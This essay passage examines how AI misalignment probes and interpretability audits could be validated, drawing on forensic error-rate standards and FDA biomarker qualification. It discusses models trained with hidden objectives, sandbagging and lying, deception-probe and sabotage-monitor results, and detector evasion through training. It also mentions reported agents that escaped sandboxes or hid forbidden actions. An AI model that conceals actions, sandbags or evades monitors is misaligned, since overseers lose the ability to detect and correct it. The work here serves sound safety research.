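The better of the two fingerprint rates comes from a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, working with the FBI Laboratory. In the study, 169 examiners each received about 100 pairs of prints, drawn from a pool of 744 pairs. They first judged whether the latent print was clear enough to use, then compared it with the known print and reported an identification, an exclusion or no conclusion. The examiners wrongly identified about 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly excluded about 7.5% of the pairs from the same person. Five examiners made a false identification, while 85% made at least one false exclusion. No two examiners made the same false identification, so an independent second examination would have caught them all.

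PCAST's rate for the same study is higher because PCAST left out the inconclusive answers. There were six false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or 1 in 604. Allowing for chance, PCAST concluded that the true rate could be as high as 1 in 306, and that in the other study it could be as high as 1 in 18.

Inconclusive answers matter far more in firearms analysis, where examiners compare the marks that guns leave on ammunition. In the study PCAST relied on, run by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cartridge cases from different guns. They correctly said the cases came from different guns 1,421 times, wrongly said they came from the same gun 22 times, and reached no conclusion 735 times.

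| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out, as PCAST did | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Examiners defend counting "inconclusive" as a correct answer by arguing that some marks hold too little information for a conclusion. The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich object that an examiner could then earn a perfect score by answering "inconclusive" in every hard case. The cartridges in a study came either from the same gun or from different ones, and an examiner who could have determined that they came from different guns but did not has missed something that might help a defendant.

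Neither extreme seems right, because examiners called about 1% of the same-gun comparisons inconclusive, against 34% of those from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore fairly strong evidence that the guns were different, although a jury would probably hear it as neutral. Some laboratories forbid examiners to rule out a gun on fine marks alone if its make and type match, which may explain much of the imbalance. The most informative report gives all three counts for each kind of comparison, so that readers can calculate the rate they need.

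Average error rates also hide differences between examiners. Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. A jury that hears the overall rate learns little about the examiner who is testifying, so PCAST wants each examiner to take rigorous proficiency tests and report the results.

### Objections to PCAST

The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had created its own criteria for validity without showing that scientists accepted them, and had applied them inconsistently. The first objection is weak, because repeatability, reproducibility and measured accuracy are ordinary requirements in metrology, and there was little reason to exempt fingerprint and firearms examiners from them.

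The charge of inconsistency has more merit. PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis, although one study suggested that it might be wrong as often as 1 time in 18. It did not accept firearms analysis, where the upper estimate was 1 in 46, because that field had only one suitable study, which had not appeared in a journal, and a single study cannot show that a result is reproducible. But the two fingerprint studies gave rates that differed by a factor of 25, which is weak evidence of reproducibility. PCAST's rule favors a field that has run two studies, whether or not they agree. The rule did encourage more testing. In a later study of firearms examiners, led by Keith Monson of the FBI Laboratory, the false-positive rate was below 1%, with inconclusive answers again counted as acceptable.

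The FBI also disputed PCAST's claim that only proficiency testing can establish validity as applied, and said that a National Academy of Sciences report had taken a different view. PCAST's position is hard to avoid for subjective methods, because if nobody can inspect an examiner's reasoning, the remaining evidence of skill is how often the examiner gets known cases right. Forensic scientists answer that volunteers in a study know they are being tested, and that the samples may be easier or harder than those in real cases. This is a good objection to particular studies, and it resembles the doubt about planted models, but it does not justify claiming a lower error rate than the studies found.

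Other critics pointed out that nobody had peer-reviewed PCAST's report, and the American Congress of Forensic Science Laboratories (2016) protested that it portrayed commonly used methods unfavourably. In January 2017 PCAST (2017) approved an addendum responding to the comments. The FBI had said that PCAST overlooked published studies, but when PCAST asked for them, the Department of Justice replied that it had none to add.

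Some practitioners worried that excluding bitemarks would make it harder to convict the guilty. PCAST replied that the remedy was to develop valid methods, though it doubted that bitemark analysis could ever become one. It also said that detectives may follow leads from an unproven method, because other evidence can later confirm or refute them, but that a trial needs a higher standard.

Capra writes that most courts have not departed from their precedents despite the two reports. The test for black-boxing proposed earlier looks at how people react to a bad result. By that test, the courts' response suggests that judges trusted some of these methods because earlier judges had.

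### Applying the standard to an audit

PCAST's division between objective and subjective methods also applies to interpretability tools. A probe with a fixed threshold resembles DNA analysis, since anyone can run the same steps on the same activations and count the errors. An auditor who browses the active features of a sparse autoencoder and decides that one of them reveals an intention to deceive is more like a fingerprint examiner. Good scores for the autoencoder would not be enough to validate that judgement. Researchers would have to test the auditors themselves on many models, including some with no intention to deceive.

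An audit could also borrow PCAST's precautions against bias. FBI scientists found that examiners often changed the features they had marked in a latent print after seeing a print that seemed to match. An auditor who already knows that a model deleted a file can likewise find a feature whose label seems to explain the deletion. Auditors could avoid this by writing down what each feature means, and which readings would count as evidence, before they learn what the model did. PCAST also wanted an agency with no stake in the outcome to evaluate forensic methods. So far, the main tests of most interpretability tools have come from the developers and researchers who built them.

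Developers already report readings of model internals in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025, Anthropic looked for internal representations that seemed to track whether the model thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed these representations by steering, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic investigated incidents in which early versions of the model had occasionally taken forbidden actions and tried to hide them. It reported that features associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion were active at the time.

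These accounts describe which features were active or how behaviour changed, but not how often such readings are wrong. Anthropic has published a refusal rate for a different use, a misuse filter that relies partly on probes. In January 2026 it said the filter refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Since nearly all of that traffic is presumably innocent, the figure is a fair guide to false alarms per request, but it does not show how many dangerous requests get through.

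PCAST calls an examiner's statement that two samples are similar "scientifically meaningless" without an estimate of accuracy. Applied strictly, that standard would rule out the concealment features as evidence of what Claude Mythos Preview represented. This seems too harsh for the steering experiment, because the change in behaviour is evidence whatever the representations are called. The standard fits the incident better, because the transcripts can show that the model hid its actions, but the claim that it represented them internally as concealment depends on the feature labels.

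PCAST's distinction between investigation and prosecution also applies to audits. If a feature leads an auditor to read certain transcripts or search part of the training data, a false lead wastes only some time. A developer who cites the absence of suspicious features as a reason to release a model needs much stronger evidence, and the relevant figure is the miss rate.

### The blind auditing game

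Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the closest thing to an examiner study for audits, a blind game at Anthropic reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective, and four other teams tried to find it.

The objective concerned reward models, which are trained to imitate human ratings and score a chatbot's answers during its training. The red team wrote synthetic documents describing 52 fictional errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher marks to recipes that contain chocolate. It trained the chatbot on these documents, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. The chatbot also exploited the other five, as well as new ones described in a prompt. This was evidence that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it believed reward models favour. The red team also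 trained it to resist questions about this tendency.

The auditors had about three days. In the first part, they looked for anything concerning. In the second, they had to explain the model's odd habit of ending poems with stanzas about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A report counted as correct if it traced the habit to the 52 reward-model errors and identified more than 90% of them.

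| Team | Access | Result | Hours worked by all members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data; sparse autoencoders allowed | Found the cause | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data; sparse autoencoders allowed | Found the cause | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data; no sparse autoencoders | Found the cause | 10 |
| 4 | Could only send the model prompts | Failed | More than 70 |

Teams 1 to 3 succeeded by finding the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the training texts they received. The single researcher on Team 1 typed in a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which autoencoder features it activated, and found one that responded to text about reward-model errors. Team 2 catalogued strange behaviours and eventually found a similar feature. Team 3 began the model's answers with a fake private note about what not to mention,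 noticed references to reward models in the continuations, and planned to search the data for them. It found the documents slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name that the red team's text generator overused.

Team 4, whose members came from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but without the training data it could not rule out simpler explanations, such as someone having trained the model directly to act this way.

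The game has several strengths that forensic studies often lack. The auditors did not know the answer, the red team fixed the grading rule, and the task took days of realistic work. But four teams examined one model, whereas an examiner study has many examiners and many samples. Every team also knew that the red team would give it a potentially concerning behaviour to explain. PCAST criticized some bitemark studies for a similar fault, because their closed-set design, in which the true source is always among the options, makes false positives look rarer than they are. No team received a model without a hidden objective, so the game cannot show how often auditors would wrongly report one.

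The audit is also a weak test of the interpretability tools. Team 3 succeeded without them. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence would have turned up the same documents, though autoencoders did better than such a search in some other cases. The documents also stated the model's secret outright, and training data might not do so for an objective that a model acquired naturally.

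The comparison with Team 4 is even less secure. Team 4 had less access than the others, but it also had different people and only one day for the second part. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be Team 4.

### What so few trials can show

Three successes in four attempts suggest a success rate of 75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99%, so the procedure could usually fail or almost never fail. All three teams with full access succeeded, but three successes are too few to establish much.

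The chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is again (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the procedure's failure rate. The largest *p* that the result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

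| Trials without an error | Rule of three | Exact upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Too few trials to use it | 63% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Three successful teams out of three are therefore compatible with a procedure that fails 63% of the time. For the two teams that used sparse autoencoders, the limit is 78%. PCAST calculated its figure for fingerprints the same way, but with six errors the numerator is about 11.8 instead of 3, and 11.8/3,628 is about 1 in 306. To claim a false alarm rate that low, the developers of an audit procedure would need to test about 920 clean models with no false alarms.

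Nobody is likely to assemble 920 teams of human auditors, but AI agents can repeat an audit many times, as they did in AuditBench. They made sixteen runs on each of 56 models, or 896 runs for each set of tools, but runs on the same model are not independent. If a model's hidden behaviour is easy to find, all sixteen will probably succeed. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 56 for a claim about how the tools would do on a new model, and closer to 14, the number of behaviours that the models share, for a claim about a new kind of hidden behaviour.

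## Could misalignment probes be qualified the way medical biomarkers are?

Even if we measured a probe's error rates on enough models, we would still need to decide what to do when it raises an alarm. Medicine has an established way to handle this problem for biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a biological process or of the body's response to treatment. For example, doctors measure troponin to diagnose a heart attack. A misalignment probe is similar because it looks in a model's activations for signs of deception or a hidden goal, which nobody can observe directly.

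### From a measurement to a benefit

Medical researchers validate a biomarker test in stages. Analytical validation shows that the test measures the marker reliably. A troponin assay, for example, has to give the right concentration on different days and in different laboratories. Clinical validation shows that the marker tracks the condition, as when troponin levels distinguish patients who are having heart attacks from those who are not. Clinical utility means that acting on the result helps patients. A test can pass one stage and fail the next, as with an accurate test for a disease that doctors cannot treat.

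The evidence at every stage applies to a particular context of use, which *The 5th Annual One Mind Summit*, a report on brain-health policy, describes as a "comprehensive and clear statement" of how people will use the marker. For example, doctors may use troponin to diagnose heart attacks, and drug companies may use it in a different context, to see whether an experimental drug damages the heart.

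| Stage | For a biomarker | For a deception probe |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical validation | Does the assay measure the protein correctly? | Are the scores repeatable, and does the threshold give the stated false-alarm rate? |
| Clinical validation | Does the protein track the disease? | Do high scores go with deception, and not with fiction, error or sarcasm? |
| Clinical utility | Do patients do better when doctors act on the result? | Does acting on the alarms prevent harm? |
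| Context of use | Which patients, and which decision? | Which model and conversations, and which decision? |

The analogy is weakest at the analytical stage. Troponin exists whether or not anyone has built an assay for it, but a probe's marker is just the pattern in the activations that the probe learned to detect. Analytical validation of a probe therefore consists of checking its repeatability and thresholds, and qualifying it depends mostly on clinical validation.

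### How the FDA qualifies a biomarker

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs a programme that qualifies biomarkers for use in developing drugs. *Extracellular RNAs as potential biomarkers for cancer* summarizes its three steps. Applicants send a letter of intent that proposes a marker and a context of use, then a qualification plan, and finally a full qualification package with the evidence. Once the FDA has qualified the marker, it is black-boxed for the stated context, meaning that any company may use it there without a new review.

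Few biomarkers reach qualification. The programme had 63 biomarker projects in development on 1 January 2026, with 53 at the letter stage and 10 at the plan stage (FDA, 2026). It had qualified 11 biomarkers since it began, and *FDA Updates DDT Metrics* (Singh Deo, 2026) reports the same total on 31 July. According to AgencyIQ, five of the 11 assess safety and one is a surrogate endpoint, which a trial may use in place of the outcome patients care about. The programme qualified three of the 11 in November and December 2025, and the one before those in 2018.

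*Hurry Up and Wait* (Collins, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, examined the programme's records and found that only eight projects had succeeded by July 2025. The group puts the median time to develop a qualification plan at 31 months, or 47 for surrogate markers. The FDA then took a median of 14 months to review a plan, against a target of seven. Regulators may trust more than 11 markers, because a company can also persuade the FDA to accept a marker for a single drug.

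Other authorities required less evidence. Publications between 1995 and 2006 suggested that S100B, a protein in the blood, could identify head-injury patients who did not need a brain scan. According to the One Mind report, emergency departments across Scandinavia were using it by 2010, while the FDA wanted compelling arguments that it would improve patients' care. The Scandinavian hospitals may have been right to use it, but the FDA had reason to ask for more than a correlation.

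### When correcting the marker killed patients

Heart attacks often damage the heart's electrical system and leave it prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, an article on the philosophy of medicine, describes the argument that a drug that suppresses these beats should prevent sudden deaths, because the beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping.

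The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, began testing that reasoning in 1987. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the investigators randomly assigned 1,498 patients to a placebo or to one of two drugs, flecainide and encainide. The patients had all had a heart attack in the previous two years, and they had weakly pumping hearts and at least six extra beats an hour. An interim analysis in 1989 found more deaths among the patients on the drugs, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo. A follow-up trial of a third drug ended in 1992 for the same reason, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts.

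The drugs suppressed the extra beats. Technicians could count the beats accurately, and patients who had many of them were in more danger. But the count failed on clinical utility, because the drugs removed the sign of danger while making fatal rhythms more likely.

Philosophers usually take CAST to show that a statistical trial should outrank a plausible mechanism. The article on sponsorship bias discusses Bennett Holman's view that CAST is instead a case of massive sponsorship bias by the drug industry. Both interpretations bear on AI developers, who have plausible mechanisms and a commercial interest in favourable results. CAST's result also had a context of use. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* criticizes guidelines for extending the warning to related drugs and other heart conditions without relevant data.

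Training a model until a probe no longer detects misalignment is the equivalent of suppressing extra heartbeats. A probe that detects misalignment well might still be a bad training target. A developer who cites a falling probe score as proof that a model has become safer is using the probe as a surrogate endpoint, and the FDA has qualified only one biomarker for that use.

### Apollo Research's probes

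The best-known deception probes came from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, in 2025. They put the same statements of fact after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be deceptive, cut off the end of each statement, and trained a linear classifier on the model's activations to tell the two sets apart. The remaining words of each statement were the same in both sets, so the classifier had to rely on the effect of the instruction. Casademunt and colleagues reproduced the probe using activations after layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B.

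The Apollo team tested the probe on other kinds of deception, including role-play and a simulated trading bot that acts on an illegal tip and then has to report to its boss. They reported a recall of at least 96% with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The method as described gives each answer one score, the average over its tokens (words or fragments of words), and sets the threshold so that 1% of honest answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the token scores from all the answers and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-play set fell from 96% to 73.2%. This is an analytical failure, which outsiders could find because Apollo had published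 its code.

Ordinary chat answers make weak negative controls because they are easy to tell from deception. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, used harder ones. Its tests had models be sarcastic, give "wrong answers only", speak as a medieval peasant, or translate someone else's lie. Apollo's probes often fired on these harmless cases, which would be a weakness in a clinical test too.

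One difficulty is that a probe's training labels may not match what it is said to detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that developers have presented some probes as deception detectors although the training data effectively make them lie detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for matching probes to particular types of deception instead of seeking a universal probe, which would in effect give each one a narrower context of use.

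### Who can confirm that a model is deceiving?

Clinical validation needs patients whose diagnosis has been confirmed by other means. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue that researchers lack equivalent confirmed cases of deception. All three worked at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai had helped build the Apollo probes. Their concern is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

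Smith and colleagues see three obstacles to labelling examples of deception. First, misleading behaviour may be a reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than a deliberate bluff. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably closer to a reflex. Second, a model may be role-playing, much as a novelist can write a liar's dialogue without lying. Much of the existing test data involves role-play, including Apollo's trading bot. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a scenario in which a Secret Service agent has reason to hide a security breach from the president, it lied as the scenario invited, but it also wrote stage directions about its posture and expression. Third, a prompt can change what a model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, Gemini kept to that identity so persistently that they think it is better described as mistaken than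 as deceptive.

Smith and colleagues also consider several workarounds, and find each useful but incomplete. Researchers could test for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. They could take labels from the model's written reasoning, but a probe validated that way might miss deception that the model never writes down. They could train a belief into a model, but would then have to check that the model had adopted it. They could study agents in realistic tasks, where an action may contradict a claim, or hope that detectors built on simple lies generalize. Smith and colleagues don't rule out such generalization, but argue that nobody can test it without some confirmed cases of deception.

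Cooney and colleagues combined two of these approaches. They trained 13 models to hide a belief, such as that the user is a woman, and kept only answers where the written reasoning showed the belief while the reply denied it. They compared four detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

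| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models, partly because the team had selected those cases by reading the same reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who proves a model holds a hidden belief has already detected the lie by some method, so the hardest lies never enter the test. The Apollo-style probe kept an AUROC of 0.75 on these models, so it still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. Much of the drop to 0.52 must have come from a threshold that was set on ordinary chat and no longer suited the model.

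*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports much better results. The researchers chose to detect known falsehoods and collected 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation itself shows whether the last statement is true. They also used larger probes that read several layers and many tokens. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each action, such as whether it had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

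On 14 simulated office and coding scenarios in which some agents had instructions to pursue a secret side task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. At a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps in Qwen3.5-397B than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. These are strong results, but the team set each threshold on the same data it used for scoring, so the false-alarm rate is 1% by construction and might differ on other data. The agents that committed sabotage were also told to do so, so they did not have to develop a motive of their own.

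The hidden-goal tests come closer to misalignment. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested a probe on eight models trained to deny a goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' work, and got AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997 on five. Comparing how likely each model was to answer "yes" or "no" when asked about its honesty did about as well, with a median of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. On one model, trained to do badly at mathematics, the probe scored only 0.63. The researchers argue that this model may not believe, when asked, that it has the goal. They support this with several tests, including one in which the AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They may well be right, but if a probe's failures can count as evidence against the labels, validating it comes close to the experimenter's regress.

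Another of the models promoted a fictional cloud company only to users on an enterprise plan. The probe detected 94% of its false denials to those users at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of the same denials to free-plan users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona talking to free users has, in a sense, no hidden goal to deny. If the probe detects nothing in one context, the model may therefore still have a hidden goal in another, which limits the probe's use in audits before release.

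### Probes that already run in production

Misuse probes, which detect dangerous requests from users, are much further along than misalignment probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings shaped the ones Google now runs in Gemini. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled attack requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Labelling a request doesn't require knowing what the model believes, and other experts can read the request and dispute the label.

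With enough labelled cases, the team could find where a probe fails. A plain linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so an attack hidden in hundreds of thousands of words of code barely changes the average. The selected probe instead averages over sliding windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| | Plain averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
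| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed, attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed, attacks spread over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed, attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Kramár and colleagues set the threshold with a context of use in mind. They minimized a weighted sum of errors in which a false alarm on an ordinary request counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They chose these weights because real attacks are rare and most users have nothing to do with them. The team also admits that the probes do little against attackers who keep adapting.

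Anthropic runs a similar system, in which a probe on Claude's activations screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. This adds about 1% to the computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper describing the system, reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break it. This is close to a test of utility, because it shows whether the alarms stop people from getting the output they want.

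Misalignment probes have no comparable supply of cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention incidents in 2026 in which agents escaped their sandboxes, hacked companies and tried to mislead people, apparently aware that their overseers would object. These are the naturally occurring positive cases that the field lacked, but there are few of them, and Smith and colleagues warned that behaviour in the wild is often at least as hard to label as behaviour in a constructed test.

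### How many alarms would be real?

Even a probe that had passed clinical validation would have trouble with rare events. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 involves deception, and that a probe catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, 100 are deceptive and the probe flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

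95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

In general, the share of alarms that are real is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. The base rate matters as much as the probe's accuracy. If an auditor ran the same probe only on conversations that already looked suspicious, and one in ten of those was deceptive, 91% of the alarms would be real.

A second test on the flagged conversations can change the result a great deal, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that the second test catches 95% of the deceptive conversations it is run on.

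| Procedure | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then a test with independent errors and a 1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Probe, then a test that repeats half of the probe's false alarms | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Two probes trained on the same examples would probably both wrongly flag sarcasm, so the second would remove few false alarms. A different kind of test is a better second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the errors of a probe and a separate text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers. The second test can also use more compute per input, because it examines only about 1% of the traffic.

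Following up alarms in this way cannot recover cases the probe missed, and it misses a few more. Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade that avoids this by accepting the probe's classification when the score is very high or very low and sending everything in between to a language model. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

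A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many deceptive runs when its threshold is set to keep false positives low. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified reports by AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed their transcripts. The probe could therefore detect signs of falsification in the transcripts, but not anything present only in Gemini's internal state.

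If one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, a single probe's false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. By the rule of three, which also applies to forensic error rates, showing this would take more than 30,000 non-deceptive conversations without a false alarm. Those are easy to collect, so the false-alarm rate is easier to validate than sensitivity, which has to be measured on deceptive cases, and those are scarce.

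Today, a statement of context of use for a misalignment probe would have to be modest. It might specify that the probe ranks one named model version's coding sessions by how suspicious they look, so that a second monitor can read the top 1%. It should add that a low score is not evidence of honesty, and that nobody may train the model on the scores. Cooney and colleagues draw a similar line between a "weak hope", that detectors contribute to a larger set of auditing tools, and a "strong hope", that they can support confident claims about what a model believes. They judge the strong hope to be well beyond current methods.

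### Patients do not change every few months

A qualified biomarker stays useful because human biology changes little from year to year. But developers replace language models within months, and a probe trained on one model's activations does not work on the next. Cooney and colleagues trained new detectors for each model, including every version they had taught to lie. A qualification process as slow as the FDA's would finish long after the model had been retired.

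Regulators could instead qualify a procedure, made up of a labelled dataset, a recipe for training the probe and a rule for setting the threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues' dataset would suit this, because its labels depend only on the transcripts and they used it on nine models. Each new model would still need its own check. On Kimi K3, their simplest probe reached an AUROC of only 0.89 in the sabotage scenarios where two larger probes reached 0.98, although all four probe designs had performed about equally on the other large models. Such a check would use planted cases, and its results might not carry over to natural ones, which is the commutability problem again.

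Unlike troponin, a model can also change in response to the test. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported in 2025 that training a model with a lie detector can make it honest or teach it to evade the detector, and the alarms stop in both cases. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a capable model might also recognize when researchers are evaluating a detector and make its lies easy to catch, saving subtler ones for later. They don't think anyone has studied this directly for lie detection.

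AI developers have one advantage over cardiologists, because they can copy the model they are testing. To run their own version of CAST, they could take two copies of a model that sometimes deceives, train one until the probe stops firing and leave the other alone. They would then count how often each copy deceives, using evidence that does not come from the probe, such as logs of the agents' actions. If the trained copy deceives at least as often as the untrained copy, the training has stopped the probe from firing without reducing deception, just as the drugs in CAST suppressed extra heartbeats without reducing deaths.

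## How far have patching, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders been validated?

Activation patching, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoders are harder to check than probes because people mostly use them to explain how a model works, and there is no known correct explanation of a naturally trained model to compare against. Researchers have instead looked for signs of error, often by changing choices that should not affect the results or by running the tools where there is nothing to find.

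### What a patch shows

If a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" tests where the model handles the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence tests where it handles the language. A patch therefore measures the effect of a difference between two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that the result applies only to the prompts that produced it. A component essential to the answer will show no effect if it does the same thing in both prompts.

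The direction of copying matters too. A researcher can copy activations from the altered run into the normal run to see what breaks the behaviour, or from the normal run into the altered one to see what restores it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine three components, A, B and C, where C produces the output from A and B.

| How C works | Altered into normal: which patches break the behaviour? | Normal into altered: which patches restore it? |
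|---|---|---|
| Needs both A and B | A, B and C | Only C |
| Needs either A or B | Only C | A, B and C |

A researcher who patches in one direction can therefore miss two of the three parts. Real models contain arrangements like the one in the second row. In GPT-2 Small, when researchers disable an attention head that supplies the answer to the indirect-object task, a backup head takes over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups compensated for about 70% of the loss, so a disabled component would look about a third as important as it was.

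Patching results also depend on how the researcher alters the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping key words for similar ones with adding random noise to the numbers that encode those words. In GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak in the effect of patching around layer 16, which would suggest that the model recalls facts there. That peak was two to five times as high as the one from swapped words, which barely stood out. Noise also made one attention head in GPT-2 Small appear to hurt performance on the indirect-object task, although earlier work had shown that it helps. That head reads the noisy input directly, so the noise had probably stopped it from working normally.

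Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, which is how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead can hide components that work against it. In large models, researchers often replace patching with attribution patching, which estimates many effects at once by assuming that the output changes in proportion to the change in activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) notes that circuit discovery and large-scale circuit tracing both rely on this approximation, so they can inherit its errors.

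### When the patch creates the mechanism

Patching can also push a model into states it never reaches on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. If natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, a patch that combines the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The paper measures such shifts for three common interventions. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it triggers a computation the model does not ordinarily use.

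The best-known case concerns patches to a single direction within a component's activations. Researchers often find the direction with distributed alignment search, the trained method that came top at locating variables in the MIB benchmark. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed with a tiny network how such a search can go wrong. The network copies its input *x* to its output through three hidden units:

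*h*₁ = *x*, *h*₂ = 0, *h*₃ = *x*, and output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Only *h*₃ carries the input to the output. The unit *h*₁ has no effect on the output, and *h*₂ could affect it but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The runs differ along this direction because *h*₁ differs, and the patch spreads that difference over both units, changing the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had found where the network stores its input.

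Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that encodes which of the two names comes first, once in an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant and once in the residual stream. They then removed from each direction the part that cannot affect the output.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
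|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

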